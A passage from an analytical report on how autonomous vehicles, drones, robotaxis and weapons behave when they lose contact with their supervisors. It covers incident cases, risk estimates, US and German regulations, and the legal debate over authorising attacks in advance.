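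Losses are too rare for a simple count to give a useful estimate of risk. If a vehicle has survived all 20 of its missions, the count gives a risk of zero, which is not credible. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, used faults instead, which are much more common. They took 63 faults and incidents from the history of Autosub3, which replaced Autosub2, and eight experts judged how likely each would have been to cause the loss of the vehicle in a particular environment. The environment matters because a fault that only ends a mission in open water can mean losing the vehicle under an ice shelf.

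They combined these judgments with the distance at which each fault had occurred. The method is a version of the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. In simplified form,

chance of surviving to distance r = product of (1 − P/n) over all faults up to r

Here P is the experts' probability that a fault would have led to a loss, and n is the number of past missions that reached the point where the fault occurred. If the vehicle was actually lost, P is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

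Take an invented history of 20 missions. Two faults occurred within the first 10 kilometres, which all 20 missions completed, and the experts give each a 50% chance of causing a loss under ice. A third occurred at 50 kilometres, a distance that only four missions reached, and they give it 10%. The chance of surviving to 50 kilometres is

(1 − 0.5/20) × (1 − 0.5/20) × (1 − 0.1/4) = 0.927

so the risk of loss is about 7.3%. The third fault reduces the result as much as either of the first two, although the experts think it five times less dangerous, because so few missions went that far. Estimates for long missions thus depend on very little experience.

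The calculation also suggests that the risk could easily be reduced by running the vehicle's first 10 kilometres in open water, where the crew can recover it if an early fault appears. Only the third factor then remains, and the risk falls to 2.5%. Over six such missions, the chance of keeping the vehicle rises from about 63% to 86%. This assumes that faults depend on the distance since launch. The open-water run would not reduce the risk from faults that appear only near ice, such as navigation errors caused by sonar echoes.

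Brito, Griffiths and Challenor applied their method to a planned campaign by Autosub3 beneath Pine Island Glacier. In 2009 the vehicle made six missions there, covered about 510 kilometres under the ice and came back each time. This record is encouraging but does little to test the estimate, because a vehicle with a 7% risk of loss on each mission would survive six missions more often than not. The experts' judgments, like p and q in the act-or-wait model, leave out faults that nobody has seen yet.

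The estimate is still useful for deciding whether to send the vehicle. An owner who knows the risk is nearer 7% than 30% can weigh it against the value of the data and see which repairs would reduce it most. Rover teams make similar judgments when they allow a drill to slip but not a wheel to sink. In both cases, people have time to plan, the robot is very expensive, and almost no one is close enough for it to hurt.

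The main difference is that stopping is safer for a rover on Mars than for a vehicle under ice. A rover that halts on firm ground can wait three weeks for instructions and then send the data that explain the fault. A vehicle under ice uses up its battery whether or not it moves, and it can't deliver its data until it comes out. When Opportunity got stuck, engineers learned enough to change the way later rovers drive. Most of the evidence about Ran's loss disappeared with the vehicle, so its operators may never know whether the script, the vehicle or the ice caused it.

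## Lost-link rules and failures in drones and driverless vehicles

Drones and driverless cars can hurt bystanders when they lose contact because they operate above or among them, whereas a rover on Mars or a vehicle under an ice shelf seldom can. Their outages are also usually much shorter, so the machine's behavior in the first seconds and minutes matters most. If that behavior goes wrong, it helps to know whether the machine had no fallback, had a bad one, or failed to carry out a good one.

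### A drone's lost-link sequence

Many drones respond to a lost link in much the same order. They detect the loss, wait in case the link comes back, climb or hold their position, and then fly home or land, but each of these steps is wrong in some places.

| Step | What the drone does | Where it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Measures the time since the last valid message | Commands still arrive, but the pilot's picture has gone |
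| Wait | Carries on or hovers for some seconds | The drone is heading for a runway |
| Climb | Rises above trees and buildings | A helicopter is passing overhead |
| Hold | Hovers or circles | The battery is low, or there is a crowd below |
| Return | Flies to a stored home position | A crane is in the way, or the ship it took off from has moved |
| Land | Descends where it is | It is over a motorway or a lake |

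Detecting a lost link is difficult because a drone can only measure its own end of the link. If its transmitter fails but its receiver still works, commands keep arriving and the lost-link sequence never starts, even though the pilot's screen has gone blank. One solution is for the ground station to stop transmitting when it no longer receives reports from the drone, so that the drone also detects the loss.

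The waiting time must balance unnecessary returns against the distance a drone flies without supervision. On the 5G networks that Melo and colleagues studied, a drone at 300 metres that turned for home after 2.2 seconds without contact would do so more than once per kilometre and might never complete a delivery. If it waits ten seconds at 14 metres per second, it covers 140 metres while nobody can stop it, which is fine over farmland but too far near an airport. The pilot can set a different waiting time for each stretch of the route, but only before the link fails.

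Climbing usually helps a drone that has its own radio, since fewer trees and buildings block the signal. It may not help a drone on a mobile network, because the antennas on the masts mostly point at people on the ground.

Flying back can take far more energy than flying out. A drone with an airspeed of 14 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in less than four minutes with an 8 metre-per-second tailwind, but needs almost fourteen minutes to return against the same wind. The drone therefore has to work out for itself when to land instead of returning.

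Checking the fallback beforehand is also more work than checking the flight plan. The plan is a line on the map, but the link can fail anywhere along it, so the pilot has to check the whole area covered by the possible straight routes home. The drone could instead retrace its outward route, which the pilot has already checked, but this takes longer and uses more battery.

Operators can also plan routes with fewer outages. In December 2026, the British telecoms company BT and its partner Dimetor launched a planning service that combines data on mobile coverage and population density, according to AZoRobotics' *BT Launches AirborneRF, Accelerating the Path to Safe, Routine Drone Operations* (2026). BT had already supplied coverage data for drones that carry blood samples between London hospitals. Such data should help operators avoid known coverage gaps, but operators can't use it to predict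 every network failure.

### Two aircraft that didn't come back

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is a US Navy helicopter drone that weighs up to 1.4 tonnes. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with one about 75 minutes into a test flight, FlightGlobal reports. A program should have brought it straight back to the airfield, but AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy officer as saying, "That did not happen as planned."

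Instead, the Fire Scout flew about 37 kilometres north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman who placed the aircraft about 40 miles from the city. The operators switched to another ground control station and regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault, while The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a user's action also contributed.

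The Fire Scout's fallback, returning to a nearby military airfield, was sensible, but the software didn't carry it out. Checking the orders would not have revealed this, because they were correct. A separate onboard computer enforcing a boundary might have stopped the aircraft, as long as the same fault didn't affect both computers. A second control station eventually restored the link, so a spare way to reconnect can be as useful as a better fallback.

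A more dangerous civil case occurred in July 2019 at Goodwood in southern England, when a remote pilot lost control of a 95-kilogram demonstrator for a flying racing car. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the operators used a kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and fell when its battery ran out. It hit the ground about 40 metres from occupied houses. A kill switch on the ground works only if its signal reaches the aircraft, so it's a poor last defence when the aircraft has stopped responding to its pilot. An onboard height limit wouldn't have depended on a signal from the ground.

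A fallback can work as designed and still surprise other people. For years after the Fire Scout's flight, the US had no standard lost-link procedure for its civil airspace. The authorities agreed on a procedure with each operator for a particular aircraft and mission, so an air traffic controller couldn't assume that two drones would do the same thing after losing their links.

### Remote advice and remote driving

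An outage during remote driving leaves a car without a driver. If the car drives itself and only asks a person for advice, such as whether it may pass a parked lorry, an outage just delays the answer, and the car can wait if it's in a good place to do so.

Robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to varying degrees, according to a news report on LexisNexis. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, has "fleet response" agents who answer requests from its cars. Waymo therefore depends much less on a fast link than a company that steers its cars remotely, but it still needs enough agents to answer the requests.

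### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut electricity to 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that the cars blocked main roads and, according to a city official, obstructed emergency vehicles.

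Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some waited too long for an answer.

A surge in requests can quickly overload a remote support team. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long. If a power cut raises the rate to 25, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes even if its link works perfectly, which is as bad for that car as a five-minute outage.

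On a single-lane street that carries one vehicle every six seconds, a car that stops for five minutes holds up 50 others. At seven metres each, they form a queue 350 metres long, which may block several junctions. Some of them may also be robotaxis; Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-help system treats each car separately.

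The cars therefore had a fallback and carried it out, but it was wrong for a whole fleet in a power cut. In the act-or-wait model, the loss from waiting, W, is small if one car stops at one dark traffic light, because its passenger loses a few minutes. W is larger if it includes the delay to 50 other vehicles, one of which might be an ambulance. Robots that share an instruction also tend to fail together, and here a single event made many cars send the same query.

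Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention the networks. The cause matters because a bigger team would fix a backlog but wouldn't help a car that can't reach the team. Waymo also leaves out how many cars stopped and for how long. Those figures would be more useful than the number of successful crossings, because one car that blocks a junction for ten minutes can undo the benefit of many that cross it smoothly.

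As the power cut went on, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking was a better fallback than stopping in the road, but the instruction had to reach the cars over the link. A car could store a similar rule and apply it without the link, such as moving to the kerb if nobody answers within a minute.

Waymo has since begun to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This should prevent much of the backlog of requests to staff, but it also removes a human check from some crossings about which the car was unsure. Waymo introduced the check as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Dropping some of these checks could cause accidents if staff often changed the car's decision, but would matter little if they nearly always confirmed it. Waymo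 hasn't published how often staff changed the decision.

A power cut is also a fairly mild test compared with an earthquake. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Within a few minutes, an earthquake could cut the power and the mobile network, block streets with rubble and send out every ambulance in the city. Koopman's demand is reasonable, since nobody can expect remote staff to sort out hundreds of cars in those conditions.

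### A delivery robot in Seoul

Small delivery robots that drive on pavements are less dangerous because they are light and slow. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that after two years of commercial service in Seoul, robots from Woowa Brothers covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Woowa Brothers is the company behind the South Korean delivery app Baemin. The figure comes from the company's own records, as reported by The Korea Times, and not from an independent study.

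The remaining 0.8% is 8 metres in every kilometre, roughly the width of a two-lane road. Rojas writes that people mostly step in at crossings, building works and sudden obstacles, so those 8 metres may well include the most dangerous part of the trip. Measuring by distance also understates how much help robots need, because a robot with a stuck wheel may need help for ten minutes without moving.

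Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of the original rate, and one operator can now supervise more than 20 robots instead of two or three. By the neglect-time formula, an operator who spends a minute on each intervention can supervise 20 robots only if each runs alone for 19 minutes between interventions. If outages last up to five minutes, the limit drops to 15 robots. A company that bases its staffing on good conditions may therefore have too few operators when conditions worsen, as Waymo did.

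Serve Robotics, a US company with more than 2,000 such robots, reported in December 2026 that a new driving model had cut interventions by a third and that the robots moved over 50% faster in crowded places. Fewer interventions make a robot less dependent on its link, but higher speeds leave a remote operator less time to stop it, so more depends on the robot's built-in limits. These can also fail, as when a Serve robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. The company said the system for giving way to pedestrians had put the robot in the man's path.

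Pedestrians sometimes help stuck delivery robots, a fallback that the designers may not have planned. Researchers who studied online videos found seven pedestrians who had pushed a stuck robot. This works well for a machine the size of a cool box, but not for a car or a drone.

### Rules for drones in the United States

US rules avoid much of the problem by keeping most drones in sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that, under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight. If the link to a nearby drone fails, the pilot or an observer can at least see where it is going and warn people.

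The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, on 7 August 2025. The law gave it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. As of 3 December, the rule had been under government review since July, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

Under the proposal, operators would have to ensure reliable communications and have procedures for lost links, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They would also need the FAA's approval for the area in which they fly. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* adds that they would have to assess hazards and ensure good radio coverage before each flight, particularly to prepare for lost links. These duties mostly concern preparation, which makes sense for a drone that its operator cannot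 see. However, requiring a procedure does not guarantee that it will suit the place where the link fails.

Pilot Institute, a training company, describes several other provisions that affect lost links. Drones couldn't use unlicensed radio links, such as ordinary Wi-Fi, within a mile of a group of ten or more people. This is sensible because anyone nearby may be using the same frequencies. One person could monitor several drones, and a company with a delivery permit could operate up to 100. If a mobile network failed, dozens of drones might then return to the same landing area at once, much as the power cut stopped many robotaxis together. The operator would have to plan how they all land, even if each return were safe on its own.

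The FAA's proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace. A drone that has lost its link to its supervisor can still avoid aircraft whose broadcasts it receives. If an aircraft doesn't broadcast, its pilot has to spot a small drone that may have just left its planned route. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. Ryan also mentions a later report in which the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found gaps in the FAA's plans for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

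The proposal covers attacks as well as accidental outages. Operators would have to report any cybersecurity incident that caused them to lose control of a drone, according to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*. These reports could reveal attacks that would otherwise look like ordinary lost links.

### Rules for driverless and remotely driven cars

A California law passed in 2024, AB 1777, lets emergency officials designate an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. From July 2026, the manufacturer has two minutes to pass such an order to its fleet. This would help if the cars were blocking a fire engine and the network still worked, but much less in a disaster that also took down the network, because the order travels over the same kind of link as the cars' other communications.

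Germany has much more detailed rules for remote driving. They appear in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), under *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge*, and have applied since 1 December 2025. A remote driver may control only one vehicle at a time, at no more than 80 km/h. The video delay and the command delay together should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If they do, the control station has to calculate and display a lower speed, which the remote driver must then reach safely:

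adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 / total delay in seconds

At the lower speed, the car travels no further during the longer delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h must slow to 40 km/h. If the delay persists, the calculation repeats from the new speed, reducing it to 32 km/h and then about 26 km/h. The Luxembourg car's average video delay alone would have exceeded the limit. During a 4-second spike like those in Minneapolis, a driver at 50 km/h would have to slow to 2.5 km/h while using video that was already seconds old.

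If the car loses a connection it needs for remote driving, it must detect the loss without relying on the driver. It must then be able to stop without endangering others, in as safe a place as possible, and turn on its hazard lights. Remote driving may resume only after someone has found and fixed the cause. The car must also have automatic emergency braking that works independently of the system that makes this stop.

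These requirements are demanding because a company may choose remote driving to avoid building a car that can drive itself, yet the car must still find a safe place to stop without help. This may be harder for a simpler car, since even the self-driving cars in San Francisco stopped in bad places.

The German authorities also check the route before they approve it. The operator must submit data on mobile coverage and bandwidth. The authorities must examine tunnels and narrow streets where the signal may be poor, and test the safe stop under real conditions in the area where the car will drive. This is a better check than a test on an empty track because it can reveal a street with nowhere to pull over.

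However, the authority disregards shortcomings of the route that would appear only in cases of force majeure or exceptional circumstances. A citywide power cut might well qualify. With one driver for each car, a backlog like Waymo's couldn't arise in the same way, but a network failure could still stop every car in the area at once. The rules require each car to stop safely, but an authority could apply them correctly without considering what happens if 50 cars stop on the same street.

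The ordinance is an experiment that ends on 30 November 2030. Its legal basis is disputed. Germany's transport ministers called that basis unsuitable in October 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*. The ordinance should produce better evidence than the San Francisco power cut did, because whenever a link breaks during a drive, the car must save data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after, and the operator must send them to the Federal Motor Transport Authority without delay. The armed forces, the police and the fire service are exempt where their official duties require it.

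## Combat: jamming, prior authorisation and the rules on force

Civil links mostly fail by accident, but in war an opponent breaks the link on purpose, often when losing it does the most harm, and then watches what the robot does. Armed forces have responded with links that are harder to break and with weapons that depend less on the link. These weapons raise a question that rarely comes up for robots on Mars or in coal mines: whether a commander can permit an attack before anyone knows what the weapon will find.

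### An opponent who chooses the outage

A jammer blocks a radio link by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequencies. It only has to run when the pilot needs the link. Even if a drone's link works for 99 minutes out of 100, the pilot can't use it to identify a vehicle if the jammer blocks it during the minute when that has to be done.

An opponent can also feed the robot false information, for example by broadcasting fake satellite-navigation signals, setting out inflatable tanks, or making a protected ship look like a warship, as in the naval hospital-ship scenario. Once a drone has shown the same fallback behaviour a few times, the enemy can learn to predict it and plan around it.

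| What the drone does without a link | What an opponent can do about it |
|---|---|
| Hovers or lands | Shoot it down or capture it |
| Returns to its starting point | Turn back every attack by jamming, and follow the drone to its crew |
| Flies on without attacking | Keep jamming, so that the supervisor can neither see nor redirect it |
| Attacks a target that a person chose earlier | Move the target, or put something else in its place |
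| Looks for targets itself | Lure it with decoys, perhaps towards civilians |

A commander could vary the fallback so that the enemy can't rely on it, but the drone's own side would then find it harder to predict where the drone is and what it is doing.

Capture is a serious loss in itself. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had cut the drone's link and fed it a false position so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, but on either account the US lost the aircraft and Iran got to study it.

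A poor link can also lead to friendly-fire deaths. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so its operators could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The operators were in charge throughout, but they had an incomplete picture of the airspace and about a minute to decide, which left them few means of correcting the system's error.

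### Ukraine: cables and onboard guidance

The war in Ukraine has tested radio links harder than any staged trial. Both sides use large numbers of small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study for the London defence institute RUSI, Watling and Reynolds (2025) estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Jamming was only one of the causes. Even so, they attributed 60 to 70% of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment to small drones.

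*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), by a volunteer who flew such drones, gives a much smaller but unusually frank count. Jajcay's team hit the intended target on 43% of its sorties, or on 20 to 30% if the count includes missions it had to abort before take-off.

Some drones avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable instead of radio. The drone unreels a thin glass fibre behind it, and a radio jammer can't interfere with the light inside. The pilot also keeps a clear picture close to the ground, where a radio signal often fades behind trees and hills. Russian units began flying these drones in 2024 and used many of them in the Kursk region to attack Ukrainian supply routes before Ukraine's retreat in March 2025. Ukrainian units adopted them too.

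The fibre can snag or break, like the rescue robots' cables. Its length, often 10 to 20 kilometres in early 2025, limits how far the drone can go, and the spool's weight makes the drone less agile. For human supervision, though, fibre is the better remedy, because the pilot can still see the target and call off the attack.

The other way is onboard guidance for the last part of the flight. The pilot chooses a target while the link works, and the drone keeps steering towards it if the picture disappears. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs on average between one and two drones per hit instead of between six and seven.

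That gives armies a very strong reason to adopt such guidance, even if the true gain is smaller than the figures suggest. The figures aren't from a controlled trial, and pilots may have used the better drones on easier targets. Adoption also started low, with AI guidance on only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024, or one in 200.

These drones track a target by its appearance, so they won't detect a change in its status, such as soldiers abandoning a vehicle or a medic climbing in. This seldom matters if the drone is unsupervised for only a few seconds, but it would matter much more over 20 minutes.

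Ukraine's security service, the SBU, went further on 1 June 2025, when it attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 drones launched from lorries. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal and continued on their own along planned routes to designated aircraft. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials told Reuters that the attack had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. If the SBU's description is right, this is one of the clearest public examples of prior authorisation, meaning permission given in advance for an action taken when the supervisor may be out of reach. The conditions for it were unusually favourable, because bombers parked at a military airfield don't move much and are hard to confuse with anything civilian.

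### The American clause on lost communications

In November 2012, the U.S. Department of Defense adopted a rule for lost links in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The rule covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what a person has selected, on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, such a weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" other than those "previously selected by an authorized human operator".

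Under this clause, a drone could finish an attack on a chosen ship during an outage but could not look for another target. The clause didn't apply to autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves whether or not the link works. Those generally needed approval from senior officials instead.

The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), no longer contains the clause. Much of its effect survives in the definitions, but what was a flat design rule for one category of weapon is now, in effect, a test of which category a weapon belongs to. A semi-autonomous weapon still attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and it is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when jammed has such a mode, so it would normally need approval before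 development and again before use.

The directive also requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must break off or get further input from its operator, and during an outage it can only break off. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area is new. He concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The directive sets no maximum for either, so the limits can still be very wide.

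Another change in 2023 makes the link more important. Defensive weapons that select incoming missiles or aircraft under an operator's supervision can skip the senior review. Under the old rules, Scharre explains, people had to be at the same site so they could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned, but they may now be elsewhere. Yet the directive defines such weapons as ones that operators can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable, even after a failure, and it counts jamming as a cause of failure. Read strictly, that definition excludes a weapon that its operator can stop only by radio, so such a weapon would need a second way to be stopped.

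Even officials describe the policy inconsistently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls this requirement a myth. The directive's text supports this view, since it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise hours before an attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that nobody has defined what level is appropriate or said who decides. It also criticises the provision that lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review when military need is urgent.

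The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum doesn't mention lost links, but it requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either remotely during an outage, so the department will have to state in the new directive whether limits set in advance are enough.

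The rules on force may also have to define what counts as the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This matters for prior authorisation because software may have proposed the target that a person "selected". If the person approved a long list in a few minutes, they formally made the selection but may have exercised little judgement.

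Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

### Geneva, November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. CCW decisions require consensus, so any member can block one.

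Løvold (2026) gives an almost hour-by-hour account of the convention's latest review conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, Monday 16 November, but early in the week a clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states at the halfway point (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

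By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. Delegates then tried a "framework protocol", a plain protocol, and an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, they considered a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. An hour and a half later, states dropped both and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

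Accounts differ on who was responsible for the failure. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia and reports that the convention's 128 countries will continue talks until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames American opposition. Løvold, who clearly sides with the treaty's supporters, says both countries weakened the text over several months and Russia refused the final wording. In either case, the general law of war applies to a commander with a jammed drone, and this process is unlikely to produce a new rule on autonomous weapons before 2028.

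The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch counts it among those that see an urgent need for binding prohibitions and regulations. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on the situations in which they may be used, such as only where there are no civilians. It also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene and switch them off in time.

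Most of these limits can work without a link, because a designer can build them in or a commander can set them before launch, but timely intervention needs one. If a treaty adopted the ICRC's proposals, states would therefore still have to decide whether a weapon must stop attacking when it loses contact or may continue if the other limits are tight enough.

### A target, a class or an area

People who argue about prior authorisation often have different permissions in mind.

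| Permission | Example | What the weapon must settle alone | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named target | The warship that a patrol identified this morning | Whether this is the same ship | Semi-autonomous |
| A class of targets | Any tank of a certain model | Which objects belong to the class | Autonomous |
| A class within an area | Any such tank in one valley before dawn | The same, plus its own position and the time | Autonomous |

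The US directive draws its dividing line after the first row. A particular flotilla counts as a group that a person has selected, but a model of tank doesn't. Permission to attack anything in an area would normally be unlawful because it doesn't distinguish soldiers from civilians. An area is therefore useful mainly for limiting where a class of target may be attacked.

Limiting the area in which a weapon operates can be very effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon correctly recognises 99% of army lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for them. In a region with 10 army lorries and 1,000 civilian ones, it will target about 10 of each, so about half its targets are civilian. If the commander confines it to a stretch of road with the same 10 army lorries and only 50 civilian ones, the expected number of civilian targets drops to 0.5, or about one target in 21, with no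 improvement to the software. But the second figure depends on the commander's estimate of civilian traffic, which may be wrong by the time the weapon arrives, and both figures will be wrong if the enemy paints army lorries to look civilian.

Time works in a similar way. Suppose that something happens about once every ten hours, on average, to make an attack on a given target unlawful. Civilians might take shelter in the building, for example, or its defenders might surrender. If such changes come at random, the chance of at least one during a period t is

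1 − e^(−t/10), with t in hours

This is less than 0.1% for a missile that flies for 30 seconds, and about 18% for a drone that has been out of contact for two hours. Real rates vary enormously, and a parked bomber's status will change far less often than that of a bus station near the front. The calculation explains why people who accept a homing missile may reasonably object to a weapon that circles for hours, even if both have the same software and named target.

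### Can a commander decide in advance?

Like Brutzman and colleagues, supporters of prior authorisation compare commanders of out-of-contact robots with commanders who answer for other units they can't reach, such as submarines and patrols behind enemy lines. A commander who gives an unlawful order is still legally responsible for it if the radio later fails. Commanders can also be held responsible for crimes they should have foreseen and did nothing to prevent. Brutzman and colleagues hold that releasing uncontrolled robots with potential for lethal force at sea is illegal, so their case depends on advance orders counting as control.

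Supporters can also point to weapons that people have long accepted. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes munitions that complete an attack on their own after a person fires them. Artillery shells can't turn back either. If it is lawful to fire a shell at a bridge based on a report a few minutes old, it is hard to see why using a drone with the same target and the same delay should be unlawful, particularly if the drone can detect that the bridge has gone.

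The main legal objection is that the facts which make an attack lawful have to hold when the attack takes place. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, defines a military objective partly by whether destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Wounded and surrendering soldiers are also protected. (The US has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of the same rules as binding custom.)

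Because nothing can become apparent to the commander during an outage, it is better for the commander to carry out the verification beforehand and authorise the attack only for as long as the result is likely to hold. That might be days for a fixed military installation and less than a minute for a lorry in a town. On this view the law does allow prior authorisation, but with a time limit that depends on the target, not on how long the jamming lasts. One could argue instead that the duty to cancel never arises during an outage. That argument would reward armies for not checking, so it is a poor one if the commander chose a weapon that was likely to lose contact.

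The comparison with human units is weak where a task calls for judgement, as with the naval mission orders. A patrol that finds children in the building can call off its attack, and its members are answerable if they don't. The comparison holds best where little judgement is still needed, as with the parked bombers.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. *Killer Robots* (2007) starts from the principle that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. The weapon's programmers can say that they warned of its limits and couldn't foresee its choices. The commander can say that the machine chose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it can't suffer in the relevant way. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy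 to act outside their commander's control but not enough to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to hold a commander responsible for it, even one who knowingly accepted the risk that it would act unpredictably. The commander is then answering for decisions that someone, or something, else made. But Sparrow's argument is about machines that really make their own choices, and he accepts that commanders can answer for less autonomous weapons. The problem hardly arises when a drone finishes an attack on the ship its pilot selected, though it may well arise when a drone hunts for a class of targets over a wide area. Tight limits on time, area and target therefore answer much of Sparrow's objection, by keeping the weapon's choices within what the commander could foresee.

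In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin cites a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

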